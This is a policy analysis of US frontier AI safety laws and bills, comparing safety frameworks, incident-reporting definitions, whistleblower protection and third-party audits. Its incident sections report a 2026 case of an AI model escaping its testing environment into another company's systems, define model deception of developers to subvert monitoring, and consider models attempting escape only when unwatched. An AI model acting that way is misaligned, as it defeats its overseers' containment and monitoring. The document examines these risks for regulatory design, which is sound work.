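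At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies have signed by CSIS's count. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could enforce the commitments, and companies kept them unevenly. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

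By then California already had a bill, SB 1047, that required a similar document, called a "safety and security protocol". The bill was introduced in February 2024, and its final version also required developers to take reasonable care. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency. Senator Wiener then revised SB 53 to fit the report more closely, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025).

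Anthropic's transparency proposal, published in July 2025 for legislators at any level of government, would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. CSIS compares nine texts and ranks the proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest. It notes that the proposal had no security measures, such as protection of model weights. SB 53 does cover the security of weights.

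American legislators can't have got the framework duty from the proposal, since SB 1047 had one in 2024 and New York had passed RAISE the month before the proposal appeared. The proposal may still have helped SB 53 by showing that a leading developer would accept such a law. Tran reports that Anthropic was the only major developer to back the bill openly.

After California enacted SB 53, other legislators copied its framework duty with few changes. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of SB 53, the final RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as substantially identical, and finds that the June federal draft repeats some of SB 53's almost verbatim. But no single outside draft matches SB 53 closely enough to count as its source.

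The state laws leave out one part of the Seoul commitments, the companies' promise to hold back a model whose risks they couldn't control. The laws only require a developer to describe how it reviews its test results when deciding whether to deploy. A company can choose to put the stronger promise in its framework, and would then have to keep it.

### How the standard of sufficiency disappeared

Between 2024 and 2026, both California and New York dropped the requirement that precautions be reasonable. CSIS concludes that heavier bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits the outcomes but doesn't show that the reasonableness standard was the problem. SB 1047 also had shutdown duties, outside audits and liability, and Newsom's veto message criticised the bill's focus on large models. SB 53 mirrored company practice, but OpenAI, Meta and Google all still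 lobbied against it, according to Tran.

In California, the best-documented explanation is that Wiener rewrote his bill around the expert report. New York may have dropped the standard only because its final act replaced much of the earlier text, including the definitions, with California's. Company opposition could have prompted both changes, but showing that companies targeted this standard in particular would require lobbying letters or successive drafts that deal with it separately.

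Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the main case against the result, arguing that SB 53 allows a company to announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law does not require a developer to reduce a serious risk it finds in a model already on the market. A company can also drop a commitment it no longer likes by publishing a new policy.

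The law does make such a change visible. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the federal draft's rules on updating frameworks closely track the state laws. Under the draft, a company must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. Read literally, this would let a company drop a commitment on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public four weeks later. A drafter could close this gap by having changes take effect only after publication.

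xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the usual example of how little a framework can contain. Shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, Tran expected it to bring transparency to developers that had lagged behind, and named xAI, which had drawn criticism for its opaque safety testing. By mid-2026 the law had produced a document but not much detail. Bullock calls xAI's framework "barebones", with only a cursory and general account of how the company reduces risk, and still considers it compliant. He sees no realistic way under SB 53 to make xAI match the detail its competitors typically provide.

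### The case for disclosure

Bullock nonetheless thinks California was right to keep its law light. The usual defence is that too little is known to justify anything stricter. Nobody has settled how large a trial should be, how far results from a harmless laboratory task carry over to real weapons, or what level of risk is tolerable. A legislature that wrote answers into law in 2025 could have locked in bad tests. Companies that write their own policies can change their methods without waiting for a new law. Tran reports that several people who had opposed SB 1047, including Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic.

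Disclosure also makes a developer's safety promises enforceable. Before 2026, a California developer could ignore its own safety policy and face little more than bad publicity. Now the state can penalise it for doing so, as even Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges. Outsiders can compare frameworks only because companies publish them, and the finding that the typical framework would score about 18% depended on that disclosure.

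The second argument is weaker for companies that promise little. Making promises enforceable also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to remove specific promises. There is no good evidence yet on whether this has happened. The comparison of twelve frameworks came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so enforcement can't have caused the vagueness it found. Scoring the same companies again would show whether their promises have become more or less precise.

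The science is still immature, which is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all, because an agency can set one and revise it. The federal texts have moved toward giving an agency that power. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could choose to set the "minimum quality" of frameworks, as well as thresholds and methods for assessing risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as a power to set minimum quality standards. But both the power and the framework duty would expire three years after enactment, and companies would have the first year to write their frameworks.

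The July bill makes the rules compulsory. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. Frameworks would be due a year after enactment at the earliest, so companies would have about six months to write them to the new standard. The standard's strictness would depend on the officials in charge, and Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary at the time, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

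New York's final RAISE Act creates a similar but smaller opening by giving the state's Department of Financial Services some power to make rules, which could in theory add substance to frameworks. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

A legislature that doesn't want to rely on an agency could write minimum requirements for frameworks into the law without choosing any numbers. For each catastrophic risk the law lists, the framework would have to name a test, a result that would stop the release, and the person responsible for stopping it. Companies could still set weak limits, but they would have to state them. They could no longer comply by promising only to consider "the results of appropriate testing."

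## Requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers

A company describes its plans in a safety framework and files an incident report to tell a government agency that something has gone wrong. Whistleblower protection is for employees who want to speak up when the company stays silent. If a law defines incidents narrowly, officials have to rely more on these employees to learn about other problems.

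### What counts as an incident

SB 1047 counted an event as a safety incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Its list included the theft or escape of model weights, a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The June 2025 version of RAISE had nearly the same list. Both texts required developers to report incidents even if no one had been hurt, but let them leave out trivial events, such as an engineer opening a file of weights without permission.

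SB 53 has no general test of this kind. It lists four categories of critical safety incident, and legislators narrowed three of them between July and September 2025. Two bill analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025), allow a direct comparison:

| Category | July 2025 text | September 2025 text, which became law |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration (copying out) | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
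| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The same |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

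The committee's September analysis lists the change among several that legislators made to address opponents' concerns, but it doesn't explain why they chose a test of actual injury. One fair objection to the July wording is that "unauthorized access" would cover the engineer who opened the file. Legislators could have excluded that case with SB 1047's test of increased risk, which wouldn't have made the state wait for an injury.

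The injury test leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights, SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if someone later dies or gets hurt as a result, and the developer may never be able to connect an injury to the stolen copy. A report at that point is also much less useful than one in the first days after the theft, when officials could warn other developers and try to trace the copies.

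The catastrophe category does little to fill the gap. If a model has contributed to more than 50 deaths, the authorities will probably know that something has happened, though they may not know that a model was involved. Only the final law's deception category can require a report before any harm occurs.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, reverses some of the changes that weakened the provision in California's legislature. It lists the same four categories as SB 53, in much the same words, but removes the injury test from both weight theft and loss of control. It keeps California's late qualification on deception, which suggests that the drafters started from the final California law and took the injury tests out, instead of going back to the July 2025 version.

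Representative Trahan's revised version of the bill is meant to add near misses, events that could have become incidents but didn't. She released a summary on 19 November 2026, before the full text, according to Targeted News Service. A near-miss clause needs its own limit, because almost every failed hacking attempt against a developer could have ended in a theft. A drafter could limit it to cases where an attacker or a model got past at least one safeguard.

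Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York definitions closely, so it may well have the same gap.

### How fast, and to whom

The texts differ on deadlines as much as on definitions:

| Text | Must harm have occurred? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No, but the risk of critical harm must have increased | Attorney general | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having a reasonable belief in it |
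| RAISE, June 2025 | No, but there must be evidence of increased risk | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Same as SB 1047 |
| SB 53, final | Yes, except for deception | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE, final | Follows SB 53 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
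| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Only for the catastrophe category | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours from having a reasonable belief |

SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to the police or, under the state laws, to another suitable public safety agency. California and New York have different deadlines for other incidents, so Illinois's similarity to both doesn't show which deadline applies there.

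A reporting deadline has little effect unless the law also specifies what the company must know before the deadline starts to run. Under SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". Suppose a developer sees strong signs on 1 March that criminals used its stolen model to attack a hospital and that patients were injured, and confirms this on 11 March. If discovery means confirmation, the California report is due on 26 March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the clock starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so the report could be due on 4 March. SB 53's 24-hour deadline has the same weakness because it also starts at discovery.

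Published accounts of New York's final rule conflict on what starts the 72-hour reporting period. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* and City & State New York (2025) both describe a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the 72 hours start once the company has determined that an incident occurred. A company that takes three weeks to reach a determination would be late under the first reading and on time under the second. All three accounts date from the signing in December 2025, before the legislature passed the chapter amendment, which LegiPlex (2026) dates to 27 March 2026. The amendment's text is therefore a better basis for comparing the laws.

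The earlier AI bills are an obvious source for the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, and its phrase about a reasonable belief is almost word for word the one in SB 1047. That shared phrase is good evidence that later drafters copied SB 1047 or RAISE. The number alone could have come from several places, because laws from before 2024 also use it. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, and a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an attack has occurred.

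The Great American AI Act gave companies 15 days to report incidents, as SB 53 does, and seven weeks later the FRONTIER Act cut the federal deadline to 72 hours, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026).

Who receives the reports affects how candid companies will be. SB 53's July 2025 text sent reports to the attorney general, who would also have brought any case for penalties. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other state agencies, the legislature or the federal government. An emergency office is used to handling urgent reports but has no particular expertise in AI. New York's office will deal only with AI developers, whose fees will fund it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, and those who did could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules.

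### What goes into a report, and who can follow it up

An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items for New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

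The FRONTIER Act requires only three of these and leaves out the plain statement. Read literally, it would let a developer report only that it lost control of a model on 3 May during internal testing. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but wouldn't have to. The Canary Institute planned to ask the bill's sponsors to make the Under Secretary issue those regulations.

It also points out that the July bill gives officials no power to investigate a report. They couldn't demand documents or question staff under oath, so they would depend on what the developer chose to tell them. Aviation separates reporting from investigation. Pilots and others can report near misses in confidence, and those who report promptly usually escape discipline. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and has legal power to obtain evidence.

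The United States briefly had something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022, investigated a break-in at Microsoft and found failures that the company then worked to fix. But the board was based on an executive order, not a statute, and could not compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dissolved it in the middle of another investigation. A drafter who wants an AI investigator to outlast the officials who set it up should create it by statute.

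A company has to report only what it finds out, so one that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that barely looks. Aviation's leniency also helps with this problem, which deadlines can make worse. None of the American texts in the table gives a company legal protection in return for reporting early, but SB 53 offers confidentiality by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

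### What California has received so far

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported to California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, because the individual reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, shows no summary filed yet.

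Even that summary may not reveal much. It will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The law covers so few developers that officials may decide even a short description would identify the company. If the summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report, or the injury test excluded everything that did happen.

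A legislature could make the summary more useful, without naming anyone, by requiring it to include the number of reports in each category, the number that arrived late, and the number of voluntary reports about events outside the definition. The last figure would roughly indicate how much the definition misses.

### Testing the definitions on a real incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the company's testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. Hugging Face published its account first, and OpenAI published its own five days later, according to the Canary Institute's chronology. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act that same week. Representative Houchin, a co-sponsor, described the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. By August another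 co-sponsor, Representative Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

To apply the definitions, assume that nobody was injured, that the model's weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and that Hugging Face had to spend money on repairs.

| Text | Category that fits best | Would it require a report? |
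|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and RAISE, June 2025 | Critical failure of technical controls | Probably |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Loss of control that damages property | Probably |
| SB 53, final | Deception of the developer | Probably not |
| RAISE, final | Deception of the developer | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the model was already on the EU market |
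| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Loss of control | Probably |

SB 53 was the only one of the American texts in force at the time. Its weights category doesn't cover the incident because nobody took the weights, and the category also requires an injury. The catastrophe category doesn't apply because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI may well have lost control of the model, but the loss-of-control category also requires an injury, and nobody was hurt.

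The remaining possibility is deception. The event could qualify if the model hid what it was doing from OpenAI's monitoring, but only if the event also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the model found a hole in the test environment and used it without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests "designed to elicit" deception wouldn't help the company much, because a test of hacking skill probably wouldn't count as one.

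SB 53's July 2025 text would probably have required a report. It covered a loss of control that damaged property, and Hugging Face's repair costs could count as property damage. The late amendment probably removed that requirement in this case. OpenAI could still have reported the escape to California voluntarily, and the public wouldn't know.

Under SB 1047 and the early RAISE text, OpenAI might have argued that the model hadn't acted on its own because it was carrying out a task its testers had set. But the category for failed controls doesn't depend on whether the model acted on its own. The harder question would have been whether the escape demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The model's ability to get into another company's systems without help is fairly good evidence that it did.

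The EU code has no category for loss of control alone, but it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the code applied to a model it was still testing.

The FRONTIER Act looks like the clearest case because loss of control triggers its reporting requirement even without injury or damage, but the bill doesn't define loss of control. The Canary Institute reads the bill as requiring developers to report every escape from a testing environment within 72 hours. A developer could argue, however, that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off. The institute wants the sponsors to settle the question by defining the term to match its reading.

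Its analysis also raises a concern about making every escape reportable. Developers would have a strong reason to stop escapes. They could train models not to attempt them, but they could also end up with models that attempt them only when nobody is watching. Either outcome would reduce the number of reports, so penalising escapes without also checking the monitoring could make the reports less informative over time. Outside audits are one way to check the monitoring.

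### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can tell the government about events that their company doesn't have to report, but they may lose their jobs for it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to act on the problem. These employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and must send them monthly updates on any investigation.

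The provision is valuable because of its second ground. California already protected employees who report violations of law, but SB 53 mostly holds companies to limits they set themselves, so a frontier developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

A researcher's trial might show that a new model doubles an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon. If the company's framework promises only to consider test results, managers can release the model anyway and still comply. The researcher then has no violation to report, even though officials would want to know about the result. Similarly, a company doesn't break SB 53's reporting rule by keeping quiet about a theft of model weights that has injured nobody, so an employee who tells the attorney general may have to rely on the law's protection for reporting dangers.

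SB 53 gives this protection only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who comes across the trial results by chance may not qualify. The July 2025 text had also protected contractors, and would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that help them assess catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped contractors in the September amendments, although developers hire outside specialists for some of their most sensitive safety tests.

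Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act had whistleblower protection too, but the final act has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The protection may have been lost in the bargaining that weakened other parts of the bill, or legislators may have thought it unnecessary because of New York's general whistleblower law. Since 2022, that law has protected employees and contractors in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. Only the drafting record could show whether this was the reason. Either way, the loss is smaller than a comparison of the AI laws alone suggests, at least for people who work in New York, though many of the researchers concerned work in California.

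### The federal versions

Commentators disagreed about the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act. The Canary Institute thought it the best-designed part of the draft because it covered the whole AI industry, didn't let workers sign their rights away, and had no expiry date. Bullock considers it a serious defect of the bill that the section protects only people who report a violation of federal law. He thinks the federal version adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect those reports.

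Both descriptions can be right, because one concerns who is protected and the other what they can report. Bullock's point matters more for catastrophic risk, because a right that covers every AI worker in the country still wouldn't help the researcher with the alarming trial result.

Bullock's preferred model is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It would protect employees of AI companies who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. The researcher would qualify. Including national security, which California's wording omits, is useful because an employee who knows of a stolen AI model could report it without having to show a risk to public health.

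Companies reasonably worry that, because "danger" is a matter of judgement, an employee who has simply lost an argument about a release could take trade secrets to the government. But the word "substantial" excludes minor risks, and "specific" excludes general unease about AI. Courts also know the phrase, because federal law has long used it to protect government employees who report dangers. SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect disclosures to officials, and a drafter can keep that limit while protecting people who report lawful conduct.

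The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped whistleblower protection. Any member of the public, including an employee, could use the bill's confidential channel to report a critical safety incident, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing an employee who did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations.

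The Canary Institute suggests restoring the June section, which it thinks would take an amendment of about four lines. The restored section would protect employees who report that their company broke the new federal rules. To also protect employees who report a dangerous release that those rules allow, the drafters would need to add Grassley's wording on danger.

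## Requiring outside audits

Officials who rely on incident reports and whistleblowers learn only what people inside the company choose to tell them. An audit gives an outsider the right to look at the company's records. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. Legislators removed that requirement from the California and New York bills.

### Three different checks

Legislators use the word "audit" for three jobs that need different skills. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to run a trial with amateur volunteers before each release, and to withhold any model that doubles the volunteers' success rate at a task related to biological weapons.

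- Model testing measures the model. An outside laboratory runs its own trial and reports how much the model helped.
- A compliance audit compares the company's conduct with its framework. The auditor reads records and interviews staff to find out whether the company ran the trial and acted on the result.
- An adequacy review judges the framework. The reviewer asks whether the trial was big enough and whether doubling is a sensible limit.

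A company that promises only to consider "the results of appropriate testing" can pass a compliance audit every year. A reviewer assessing the framework's adequacy would criticise that promise, and testing the model itself might reveal that it is dangerous, whatever the company has promised.

Illinois requires a compliance audit, while the EU's code calls for model testing. The federal drafts would have one organisation do both a compliance audit and an adequacy review, according to Bullock.

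Anthropic now wants outside model testing and adequacy reviews. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was too early to say what the standards should be. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require testing by qualified third parties and let the government block unsafe releases, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the company's accompanying proposal, an outside evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report. The evaluator could object to redactions and disagree with the developer's conclusions.

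### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Bullock expects this to start a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Illinois forbids developers to make the fee depend on the findings, but auditors know that a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different firm the next year.

Pollution control offers good evidence for the worry that auditors will be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the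 old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Pollution is much easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk, so the result applies best to compliance audits, where a second auditor can reread the same records. Illinois could copy the central fund fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and an amendment could add auditors' fees to that charge.

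Licensing is the other main remedy, because a licensed auditor risks losing its licence. Illinois doesn't license auditors. Under the June federal draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors, set minimum requirements for their audits, and write rules on conflicts of interest.

### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

The federal licensing scheme descends from an academic idea. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments, they argued, lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI and would fall behind if they tried. Their alternative works in four steps:

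1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome.
3. Every company must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

Competition should lead the private regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and the risk of losing their licences should stop them from competing by being lenient.

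That threat is weak when the bad outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose one private regulator's clients run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and another's run a 1% risk. The second regulator still has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would therefore have to judge it on something other than outcomes, such as its methods or its clients' near misses, and that requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to spare the government from needing.

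Senator Jerry McNerney put a version of the idea into a California bill, SB 813, in March 2025. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models, and developers of certified models would get civil immunity for harm those models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The bill made the service voluntary, with immunity as the incentive to join, whereas Clark and Hadfield had made it compulsory.

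By January 2026 the bill called these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs) and put them under a new state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model around the country, as the bill's source. The bill closely resembles the 2019 paper's proposal, and Hadfield supports the IVO model. In a statement published by Fathom, she praises Connecticut's bill for turning independent verification into "a working framework". Fathom cites financial auditing and product certification as older models for private verification, but the combination of outcomes set by government, licensed private bodies and competition between them is more distinctive.

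| Text | Must developers take part? | Who approves the private body? | What does the developer gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield, 2019 | Yes | Government | Meets a legal duty |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | Attorney general | Immunity from civil claims |
| Virginia HB 797, February 2026 | No | Virginia Information Technologies Agency | Nothing specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed in 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Helpful evidence in private lawsuits |
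| SB 813, signed September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | Evidence a court can consider |
| Federal drafts, June and July 2026 | Yes, if among the largest | Commerce Department | Meets a legal duty |

SB 813 lost most of its content before becoming law. In July 2026 the bill still included the commission, which would have written a minimum standard for AI systems and a stricter "advanced safety standard". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission, safety standards or immunity. GovBuddy's own summary still describes the commission, so the statute is the safer source for drafters. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs, but nobody is required to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

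California has kept the procedure for recognising good auditors but removed almost every reason for a developer to use them. A company might still want an audit to show customers or a jury. The law could also matter later if the legislature decides to require audits, because the state might already have a list of qualified firms.

Connecticut's legislature passed its pilot twice in spring 2026, first in SB 5 and then in section 47 of HB 5222. Fathom reports that the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and that a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Participation is voluntary, which will complicate the evaluation. If mostly careful companies volunteer, their products may do better than others even if verification has no effect.

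The federal drafts restored Clark and Hadfield's requirement for outside audits, but only for the largest developers. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would license competing verifiers and revoke the licences of those whose work is unsound. Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### How Virginia's licence became a study

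Virginia's version started out almost as detailed as the federal one. A House committee's 2 February substitute for the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required every IVO to get a licence. Applicants would have had to name the risks they would verify, define an acceptable level for each, propose measurable targets, and prove their independence from the AI industry. The state would have revoked the licence if a verified model caused the kind of harm that the IVO existed to prevent, or if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

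Two days later the Senate's finance committee proposed a substitute for the companion bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), that called only for a study. The study became law in the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), which tells a legislative commission to examine whether an IVO framework is feasible. The commission must consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. Fathom (2026) reports that the two chambers passed the bills 84–14 and 40–0, and celebrates Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO model through legislation.

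Legislators may have made the cut to save money, since it came from a finance committee and the act includes a question about the "fiscal impact". But the February bill would have charged IVOs fees to cover the state's costs. Legislators may also have doubted that a state technology agency could tell a good plan from a bad one. The licensing scheme depended on measurable metrics for AI risk, and the act includes a question about whether any exist. The texts are consistent with both explanations.

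The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026, but there was no sign of a published version by early December.

### The audit clause that reached Illinois

State frontier AI bills took up compulsory audits separately. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. After the veto, the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened recommended third-party assessments, and in July 2025 a California Assembly committee added annual audits to SB 53. The committee approved the bill 9–0 over renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Companies would have to follow safety protocols they wrote themselves, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, pointed out, and an audit is the obvious way to check whether they do.

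The audit duty stayed in California's bill for less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed no audits in its summary of the 5 September text. Industry opposition is the most likely cause, because legislators made several other changes at that stage to satisfy opponents, but the summary does not link this change to them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California's final law nor New York's has an audit duty.

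The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, lists the contents of the audit report in nearly the same words as SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Both require "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Such specific shared wording is strong evidence of borrowing. Illinois could have taken it from SB 1047 or from an early draft of RAISE, which had a similar clause.

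Legislators rewrote parts of the clause within ten days:

| | Text of 11 May 2026 | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Auditing standard | "best practices" | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the results |
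| Findings | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations and the reasons for them |
| Officials' access to the report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |

The first four changes mostly address objections about quality and timing. The last two make the audit more lenient toward developers. An auditor who finds a dozen small breaches can now leave them out, and the attorney general may never see parts of the report that the developer regards as trade secrets.

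### What an Illinois audit will and won't cover

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines with the same thresholds as California. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty begins. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty.

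The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Cooley describes the audit as a check on compliance with the whole act, but the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and whistleblower protection are outside that section. If a developer makes promises about incidents in its framework, an auditor will have to look at how it handles them. But the developer could miss the state's reporting deadline and still get a clean audit. A drafter could fix this by replacing "this Section" with "this Act".

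The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But to protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Some of this is sensible, since an auditor's laptop would be a good target for a spy, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding months later.

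The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts early that year will have little conduct to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until 2029.

Illinois also left out a useful audit requirement from an earlier bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly by Representative Daniel Didech, would have required auditors to identify any part of a company's safety plan that was too unclear for them to tell whether the company had complied. If a company promised only to consider "the results of appropriate testing", its auditor would have had to report that the promise was too vague to break, but not judge whether the plan was good enough. The bill would also have required auditors to assess whether the company's redactions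 were reasonable, and would have let the attorney general inspect the unredacted report.

Developers can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law that the state has approved, but the state can approve only a law that requires audits at least as strict as the act's.

### Why the duty survived in Illinois

Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, said legislators kept the audit requirement because they had found enough firms able to do the work, both small specialists and the big accounting firms. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout.

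Anthropic's support can't be the whole explanation, because the company also backed SB 53, and California still dropped that bill's audits. OpenAI's change of position is a more likely explanation. It lobbied against SB 53 but testified for SB 315 when the bill already included the audit clause. OpenAI said it hoped for a common national standard, which is a reason to accept the bill as a whole but doesn't show that the company wanted audits.

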